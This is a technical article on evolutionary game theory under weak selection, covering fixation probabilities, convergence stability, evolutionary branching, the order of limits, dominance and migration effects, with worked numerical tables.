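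This agrees with the comparison of ρ_A and ρ_B for distinct strategies, which also favours the risk-dominant action in a large population with small payoffs. The integral of the gradient from 0 to 1 has the same sign as ρ_A − ρ_B because both weight every stage between the two ends equally, so a long series of small steps favours the same end as a single large step.

### Second-order effects at a singular point

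Small mutations bring the population to a convergence-stable point, but the first-order term is zero there, so the fate of the next mutant depends on terms of order δ². In 1983, Ilan Eshel distinguished convergence stability, which means that mutants closer to the point replace residents further away, from evolutionary stability, which means that residents at the point resist every rare mutant. In Lehmann and Rousset's example, selection may lead a population to eat the most abundant food, but once everyone eats it, a rare individual that eats something else faces less competition.

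Wakano and Lehmann calculated the second-order terms for an unstructured finite population. The result is easiest to follow in a large population whose members interact in pairs. Write f₁₁ for the rate at which the marginal payoff of an individual's own trait changes as its own trait increases, and f₁₂ for the rate at which it changes as its partner's trait increases. If residents are at the singular point and mutants make up a fraction p of the population, a mutant's payoff exceeds a resident's by

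½δ²(f₁₁ + 2pf₁₂).

The advantage is a straight line in p, so, as in games between distinct strategies, each measure of success depends on its value at one particular frequency:

| measure of the mutant's success | frequency p that decides | selection opposes the mutant if |
|---|---|---|
| fitness while rare | 0 | f₁₁ < 0 |
| fixation probability compared with 1/N | 1/3 | f₁₁ + (2/3)f₁₂ < 0 |
| long-run average frequency, with rare symmetric mutation | 1/2 | f₁₁ + f₁₂ < 0 |

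In a large population, the condition on long-run frequency is the same as the condition for convergence stability. The gradient's numerator is then f₁, the marginal payoff of an individual's own trait when everyone has the same value z. As z rises, an individual's trait and its partner's both rise, so f₁ changes at the rate f₁₁ + f₁₂. Wakano and Lehmann proved that the two conditions are also the same in small populations, for the Wright–Fisher and Moran processes and related life cycles. If only two types ever compete, a convergence-stable point therefore also resists mutants in the long run.

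The fixation probability alone does not provide this information, because at a singular point each of the two types can be less likely to fix than a neutral one, as can also happen with distinct strategies. The second-order term of ρ also depends slightly on the life cycle.

### When a population splits in two

Wakano and Lehmann tested their analysis on the shared-good game mentioned above, in which each partner pays for its own investment. Their payoff function, from work by Michael Doebeli and colleagues, is

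f(x, y) = 1 + b₁(x + y) + b₂(x + y)² − c₁x − c₂x²,

where x is the individual's investment and y its partner's. They chose b₁ = 6, b₂ = −1.4, c₁ = 4.56 and c₂ = −1.6, which puts the singular investment at 0.6 in a large population. Here f₁₁ is 0.4 and f₁₂ is −2.8. Rare mutants do better than the residents, but the sum f₁₁ + f₁₂ is −2.4, so the point is convergence stable.

Adaptive dynamics predicts that such a population, if infinite, splits into two coexisting types, one investing more and the other less. This is called evolutionary branching. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes the standard argument. Under the canonical equation, evolution slows to a halt as the trait approaches the singular point, so the equation cannot describe what follows. If rare mutants on both sides of the point can grow, mutants on opposite sides can coexist. If the residents' fitness is a local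 maximum, every mutant dies out in the limit of an infinite population.

The simulations allowed any number of types to coexist, and their outcome depended on mutation as well as payoffs:

| population size N | mutation rate μ | step size σ | outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | one cluster near 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | one cluster, whose position wanders |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.02 | persistent variation, but no split |
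| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | branching, with about 80 types present on average |

With the smaller mutations, the average over 10¹⁰ generations matched the predicted stationary distribution, although the mutation rate was about seven times the limit of 1/(N ln N). The prediction was also accurate for a second set of payoffs, for which the singular point was evolutionarily stable as well. Wakano and Lehmann ran that simulation for more than 10¹² generations in a population of eight. The Moran process gave a broader distribution than Wright–Fisher, as expected from its stronger drift.

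The conditions in the two-type analysis don't include the mutation rate or the step size, so they cannot explain why only one of these populations split, but a rough calculation of the trait's variance V can. While the average investment stays at the singular point, mutation adds μσ² to the variance in each generation and drift removes V/N. If the traits are normally distributed, selection against the average adds about (f₁₁/f)V², where f is the average payoff of about 4.

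When N is small, drift removes variance faster than selection adds it, and V settles at a low value. V grows without limit only if N exceeds about

1/[2σ√(μf₁₁/f)].

This threshold is about 800 for the larger mutations and 17,000 for the smaller ones, which agrees with all four outcomes in the table. Lehmann and Rousset likewise note that growing variance predicts the start of branching well, including in finite populations.

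The trait substitution sequence allows at most two types in the population, and one always takes over before a third can arise. It therefore predicts the position of the single cluster but leaves out the possibility that the cluster branches. Whether real populations branch also depends on genetics, because sexual reproduction and traits affected by many genes keep producing intermediate individuals.

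Chance affects branching even when payoffs and mutation rates are the same. In *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games*, simulated populations of 200 started from identical conditions, but only some kept two separate groups until the end. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024) suggests that when population size fluctuates, random births and deaths can themselves push a trait in one direction, so a population may leave a branching point before two types have time to establish themselves.

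### Several types at once

The gradient remains useful when many types are present, provided that they differ only slightly. Lehmann and Rousset show that the average trait then changes by

Var(z) × S(z)

per generation, where Var(z) is the variance of the trait within the population. The number of types does not matter, because each one gains or loses in proportion to its distance from the average trait. Away from singular points, the two-type assumption therefore affects the speed of evolution but not its direction.

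The fixation probability of a particular type does depend on the others. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* gives a first-order formula for any number of types in a large population. If type i has initial frequency xᵢ and constant fitness 1 + sᵢ, it fixes with probability

xᵢ + (N/2)xᵢ(sᵢ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average of all the advantages, weighted by initial frequency. Selection favours a type if its fitness is above the population average, even if a fitter type is present.

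Suppose that N = 100 and that four types with advantages 0, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.01 are equally common. The average advantage is −0.0025, so the type with advantage 0 fixes with probability 0.281, above the neutral value of 0.25. If it shared the population equally with only the fittest type, its fixation probability would be 0.4375, below the neutral value of 0.5. So in a population with several types, a mutant can no longer be judged against the resident alone.

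With constant fitness, the correction is the sum of the type's advantages over each rival, weighted by the rivals' frequencies. This sum is not enough when fitness depends on frequency. In a coordination game where players succeed only with their own type, for example, each type's fitness might be 1 + s times its own frequency. A type that holds 40% of the population is then less likely to fix than a neutral type if a single rival holds the other 60%, but more likely if two rivals hold 30% each. With N = 100 and s = 0.005, its fixation probability is 0.396 with one rival and 0.402 with two, compared with 0.4 for a neutral type. The type does better against two rivals because they gain nothing from each other's presence.

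One type can also raise another's fixation probability from below the neutral value to above it. In another example, types 1 and 2 raise each other's fitness by 0.01 times the partner's frequency, while type 3 has a constant advantage of 0.001. Without type 2, selection always favors type 3 over type 1. With N = 100 and starting frequencies of 20% for type 1 and 80% for type 3, type 1 has a fixation probability of 0.192. If type 2 instead starts at 60% and type 3 at 20%, the fixation probability of type 1 rises to 0.21, above the neutral value of 0.20. This benefit is limited because an increase in type 1 also raises the fitness of type 2, which competes with it for fixation. When the mutual benefits are equal, type 2 helps type 1 only if type 1 starts below half of the population.

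In the Hawk–Dove game, the two-type analysis can miss differences in population composition at the singular point. In a large population, everyone might play Hawk with probability z*, or a share z* of the animals might always play Hawk while the rest always play Dove. Both populations have the same average behaviour, at which every strategy earns the same payoff. In the notation above, f₁₁ is zero, so rare mutants do as well as the residents.

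Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, studied a population of pure Hawks, pure Doves and animals that play the mixed strategy. Random fluctuations keep shifting the ratio of Hawks to Doves, and selection restores it along a path that leaves slightly fewer of both on average, which gives the mixed strategy an advantage over a neutral type. If V = C/2, where V is the value of the resource, and the three types start in equal numbers, the mixed strategy takes over a little more than half the time, whereas a neutral type would take over one third of the time.

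This probability does not approach 1 as the population grows, because both selection and drift along the balanced states weaken in proportion to 1/N. In the remaining cases, the mixed strategy disappears and a mixture of Hawks and Doves persists for a long time. Lehmann's distribution correctly places the average chance of playing Hawk near z*, but it assumes every animal has the same chance. Nunn and colleagues found that a small group of pure Hawks and Doves almost never displaces a population of mixed players, so they expect the mixed strategy to dominate if mutations keep producing all three types.

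## How small the mutant's effect must be

The selection gradient gives the right answer for a deviation δ that is small enough, and the exact Moran formula makes it possible to check how small that is. For a mutant with constant fitness 1 + δ among residents with fitness 1, Allen, Sample and colleagues (2021), in *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection*, give the linear estimate

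ρ ≈ 1/N + δ(N − 1)/(2N).

For N = 100, where the neutral value is 0.01, the two calculations compare as follows:

| δ | Nδ | exact ρ | linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01050 | 0.01050 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0150 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0595 |
| −0.01 | −1 | 0.0058 | 0.0051 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 0.000003 | −0.0395 |

At δ = 0.01 the estimate of ρ is about 5% too low, and it misses 13% of the increase over the neutral value. At δ = 0.1 it misses 39% of that increase. For a mutant with a disadvantage of more than about 2%, the estimated probability is negative. The sign of selection's effect is still correct in every row, because with constant fitness ρ always rises with δ.

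The same table applies to some structured populations. Under birth–death updating, the exact formula holds on any network where all individuals are equally likely to be replaced, such as a ring. On other networks, the correction relative to the neutral value is δ times the ratio of the slope of ρ to the neutral fixation probability. Allen and colleagues calculated this ratio for all 11.7 million connected networks of ten individuals, with mutants arising in newborns. The ratio is larger than in a well-mixed population on more than 99% of these networks, so the correction stops being small at a smaller δ.

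### Why the product Nδ matters

With r = 1 + δ, the linear estimate replaces each term 1/r^k in the denominator of the exact formula with 1 − kδ. This works for the first few terms whenever δ is small, but the last term has k = N − 1, so Nδ must also be small. With N = 100 and δ = 0.1, the last term is about 0.00008, but the linear estimate gives −8.9.

If N is large and δ is small, the exact formula is close to

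Nρ ≈ x/(1 − e^(−x)) = 1 + x/2 + x²/12 − …, with x = Nδ.

The left-hand side is the mutant's fixation probability relative to that of a neutral mutant, and it depends on N and δ only through their product, x. A deviation of 0.001 is therefore tiny in a population of 100 but not in one of 10,000, where ρ is 0.0010 and the linear estimate, which keeps only 1 + x/2, is 0.0006. As x grows further, Nρ approaches x, and the linear estimate approaches half the true value.

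The biological reason is that fixation typically takes a number of generations proportional to N. A slight advantage acts in each of them, so its total effect is of order Nδ. Drift is half as strong in the Wright–Fisher process, so x is 2Nδ.

Adding more terms of the series does not help much. Lehmann and Rousset (2009) expanded Kimura's formula to fourth order in the advantage s. For N = 100, the expansion is negative when s exceeds 0.05, although the formula itself gives a fixation probability of about 0.095 at s = 0.05. In the Moran process with N = 100, the full series diverges if δ is larger than about 0.063, so adding terms cannot give an accurate approximation beyond that point.

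The 2009 paper also includes simulations of the Hill–Robertson effect, the interference between selected genes. Across 49 parameter combinations, with populations of 100 to 10,000, predictions that were wrong by more than a factor of two occurred mostly where Ns was above 2. Lehmann and Rousset also simulated a gene for helping and a gene for punishing those who do not help, in populations of 50. They ran a million trials for each setting and increased the costs and benefits up to fiftyfold. The first-order calculation predicted the direction of selection well unless selection was very strong.

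### When the order of the limits changes the verdict

Many results for distinct strategies assume that payoffs have a small effect on reproduction and that the population is large. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, showed that the order of the two assumptions matters. If one first chooses a large population size N and then makes the payoff share ω small enough for that N, Nω is close to zero. If one first chooses a small ω and then makes N large enough for that ω, Nω is very large.

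For a mutant with a constant advantage s in the Moran process, taking s → 0 before N → ∞ gives ρ ≈ 1/N + s/2. Taking N → ∞ first gives ρ ≈ s if s is positive and 0 if it is not. Both orders agree on whether selection favors the mutant, since ρ exceeds 1/N in the exact formula whenever s is positive.

In games the verdict can change. With R, S, T and P as before, and leaving ties aside, Sample and Allen's conditions for ρ_A to be above 1/N are:

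- weak selection first: R + 2S > T + 2P, which is the one-third rule;
- large population first: S > P and R + S > T + P.

The coordination game with R = 3, P = 1 and S = T = 0 meets the first condition but not the second. If ω is held at 0.001 and N increases, the exact Moran formula gives:

| N | Nω | fixation probability of A, relative to 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.13 |
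| 10,000 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00003 |

The answer changes at a population size of about 6,600. A players are at a disadvantage until they make up a quarter of the population, so drift has to carry them to 250 copies in a population of 1,000 but to 25,000 in a population of 100,000. The disadvantage at each step is very small in both cases, but over 25,000 copies it adds up to one that drift can almost never overcome.

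Any strategy that passes the large-population-first test also passes the one-third rule, because adding the test's two inequalities gives R + 2S > T + 2P. But a strategy can pass the one-third rule and fail the test, even if it does well while rare. For example, if R = 2, S = 3, T = 3.5 and P = 2, the one-third rule favours A, since 8 is more than 7.5. In a large enough population, however, A spreads only until it makes up 40% of the population, and from this mixture B is much more likely to take over eventually.

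Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B avoids the problem. Sample and Allen found the same condition for ρ_A > ρ_B in both orders of the limits, R + S > T + P, again leaving ties aside. A result about which of two strategies replaces the other more often can therefore be extended from small to large populations more safely than a result that compares a fixation probability with 1/N.

Under small-trait weak selection, the order of the limits does not affect the conclusion as long as the gradient S(z) does not approach zero as N grows. The mutant's first-order advantage has the same sign at every frequency, so a single, sufficiently small δ works for all large N. This fails in the toxin example, where S(0) is 1/N.

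We must also choose whether to take the limit of small δ or small ω. Taking δ small removes the synergy between mutants, but taking ω small keeps it. This choice is the subject of Wild and Traulsen's *The different limits of weak selection and the evolutionary dynamics of finite populations* (2007).

### From weak to stronger selection

Different models of reproduction and copying largely agree on the first-order effect of payoffs, but not on the second-order effect. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) expands ρ to third order for any process in which the number of mutants changes by at most one at a time. The first-order term depends only on the first derivative of each γ(i) in the exact formula with respect to selection strength, at zero selection. The second-order term also depends on the second derivative. In the copying process with an exact solution, the second derivative is the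 square of the payoff difference. In the Moran process with fitness 1 − ω + ωπ, it also depends on the payoffs themselves, so adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes the second-order term.

Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether strategies keep their weak-selection ranking when selection becomes stronger. In their model, each individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earns more. Mutations are rare, and strategies rank higher if the population spends a larger share of its time with them.

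For two strategies and games between pairs, the ranking is the same at every strength of selection. Traulsen and Hauert's copying process shows why. The ratio of the fixation probabilities is

ρ_B/ρ_A = exp(−ω[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)]),

where Δ(i) is the payoff advantage of A when there are i A players. A larger ω moves the ratio further from 1 but cannot move it to the other side.

This robustness is lost with more players or more strategies:

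- In games among three players with two strategies, it depends on the copying rule. Wu and colleagues give a game in which the ranking never changes under one S-shaped rule but reverses under another that looks almost the same.
- In pairwise games with three strategies, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games with randomly drawn payoffs.
- With more strategies, changes become more frequent, until they are almost certain.

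Wu and colleagues also proved that knowing how common each strategy is under very weak and very strong selection is not enough to rank the strategies at intermediate strengths. For any copying rule whose probability rises smoothly with the payoff difference, and for a sufficiently large population, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies are equally common at both extremes, but the ranking of two of them reverses in between.

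One of their examples is a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors become the most common at moderate selection strengths. According to Wu and colleagues, a strategy's rank under weak selection depends on the sum of its advantages over all its rivals, whereas under strong selection each pairwise contest is decided separately. A strategy that beats one rival by a wide margin and loses narrowly to another can therefore rank high under weak selection and low under strong selection.

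These reversals concern strategies that remain distinct. There is less scope for reversals when all the types differ only slightly in a single trait and S(z) is not zero, because the type with the higher trait value then has either the advantage in every pair of types or the disadvantage in every pair.

### Simulated thresholds

Two recent studies compared first-order thresholds for cooperation with simulations.

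Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, modelled individuals who belong to two networks. They play the donation game with their neighbours in the first network, while two opinions compete in the second. One opinion gives a payoff of r and the other a payoff of 1, whatever opinions the neighbours hold. The sum of the payoffs from both networks determines whose behaviour and whose opinion spread. On a ring of ten individuals, cooperation alone needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 8/3, or about 2.67. If the new opinion has r = 2 and starts with the first cooperator in the arrangement they studied, the threshold falls to 2.57.

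They simulated this ring and random networks of 15 and 100 individuals. Selection strength δ is the weight of payoffs in reproduction, the counterpart of ω. With δ = 0.02, the simulated thresholds agreed well with the first-order theory, even for networks of 100 individuals, where population size times selection strength is already 2. With δ = 0.2 they deviated considerably, though coupling the two networks still made cooperation easier. When this product is not small, the first-order theory can predict a threshold more accurately than the value of ρ, because the threshold depends only on where the effect of selection changes sign. Second-order terms move that point by an amount roughly proportional to the selection strength.

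Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, studied public goods games in overlapping groups, where individuals first choose one of their groups and then someone within it to copy or compare themselves with. They derived thresholds for five such rules, using an approximation that treats individuals' strategies as independent of one another. Simulations at a selection strength of 0.025, with 500,000 runs per data point, matched the thresholds on four artificial populations with different group structures. The theory also held up on data from real groups, such as co-authors and congressional co-sponsors. Cooperation spread most easily when individuals chose a successful group and copied a random member of it, because groups with many cooperators do well but defectors do best within each group.

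Simulations of this kind need many runs because the effects are so small. In a population of 100, 500,000 runs estimate a fixation probability near 0.01 with a standard error of about 1.4% of its value. An effect much smaller than that would be indistinguishable from sampling error, so the theory is most accurate under very weak selection, where simulations are least able to test it. Wang and colleagues name strong selection as a limitation of their mathematics, although they report that the theory kept some predictive value when they simulated strong selection.

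### Dominance

A small δ is not always enough for the direction of selection to be the same at every frequency. The derivation also assumes that gene copies add up in their effect on the trait. In diploids they may not. Let individuals with two mutant copies deviate from the residents by δ and those with one copy by hδ, where h measures dominance. Lehmann and Rousset's 2014 review shows that in a large, randomly mating population the mutant's frequency p changes in proportion to

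p(1 − p)[h + (1 − 2h)p].

If h = 1/2, the effects of the two copies are additive, and the bracket is 1/2 at every frequency. For a fully recessive mutant (h = 0), the bracket equals p, so selection barely acts while the mutant is rare. For a fully dominant one (h = 1), it equals 1 − p. When h ≠ 1/2, the strength of selection depends on frequency, but its direction stays the same because the bracket is never negative for h between 0 and 1.

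The weights behind the one-third rule imply that, on average, selection acts on a nearly neutral mutant in a large population as if p were 1/3, so the bracket averages (1 + h)/3. If two mutant copies together raise fitness by s, the fixation probability rises above its neutral value of 1/(2N) by about s/3 for a recessive mutant, s/2 for an additive one and 2s/3 for a dominant one. Dominance of this kind therefore changes the size of the slope but not its sign.

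The direction of selection can reverse as p increases if the trait value of individuals with one mutant copy lies outside the range between those with zero and two copies. With h = −1/2, one copy moves the trait in the opposite direction from two, and the bracket is negative until p reaches 1/4. A mutant that is beneficial in two copies then declines while rare, but its fixation probability exceeds the neutral value by s/6. The tests for initial spread and for fixation can therefore give opposite results even for arbitrarily small mutations and away from singular points.

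If relatives interact, dominance also complicates the calculation, because the gradient then depends on the probability that the ancestral lines of three gene copies, not just two, meet within a group. Lehmann and Rousset note that in several models with random dispersal the direction of selection still follows −c + rb, where r is the usual pairwise relatedness, although the derivation is less simple.

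### Traits that need two genes

Suppose instead that haploid individuals help only if they carry particular variants of two genes. If the second variant has frequency q and the genes are not associated, a fraction q of the first variant's carriers help. If an individual loses 0.001 by helping and q is 0.5, these carriers lose 0.0005 on average. The gradient for the first variant is roughly q times the gradient for a trait that needs only one gene. Its sign is unchanged, but its size varies as q drifts or evolves.

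Lehmann and Rousset's review goes further and states that the change in frequency is at most of order δ², because the association between the genes is zero at neutrality. This is correct for effects that depend on the association, which selection must first build up while recombination breaks it down. It cannot hold for the whole change if the second variant is already common, as the example shows. If q is no larger than order δ, the whole change is of order δ².

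They name two exceptions in which associations matter more. If the genes lie so close together that recombination is as slow as selection, a strong association can build up. And if animals help only those who match them at a recognition gene, the association exists even at neutrality in families or in groups with little dispersal. It then affects the gradient at first order, so a calculation that uses only relatedness at a single gene can get the gradient's sign wrong.

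### Slow mixing between groups

The first-order gradient becomes inaccurate when classes or places hardly exchange genes. For example, suppose two large patches have equal numbers of adults and exchange a fraction m of their young each generation. A mutant has a 1% advantage in the first patch and a 1.5% disadvantage in the second. The patches have equal reproductive value, so the average effect is −0.25%, and the gradient predicts that the mutant declines.

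If 20% of the young move, the mutant declines. But if the fraction that move, m, is below about 2.8%, a rare mutant increases, because most of its descendants stay where they have the advantage. With m = 0.1%, it grows by about 0.9% per generation while rare, and migration and selection can then maintain both types for a long time. When m is this small, the gradient gives the wrong sign for the mutant's initial change in frequency.

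Without selection, a difference in mutant frequency between the two patches is multiplied by 1 − 2m each generation. By Lehmann and Rousset's criterion, the first-order calculation becomes inaccurate if this factor differs from 1 only by order δ. In their sex-ratio example, the corresponding factor for the two sexes is zero, because one generation removes any difference in mutant frequency between them.

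For any fixed m above zero, the prediction holds again if the mutation is small enough, and δ has to be smaller when the groups mix less. If the mutant's advantage and disadvantage are both ten times smaller, the critical value of m falls from about 2.8% to 0.3%.
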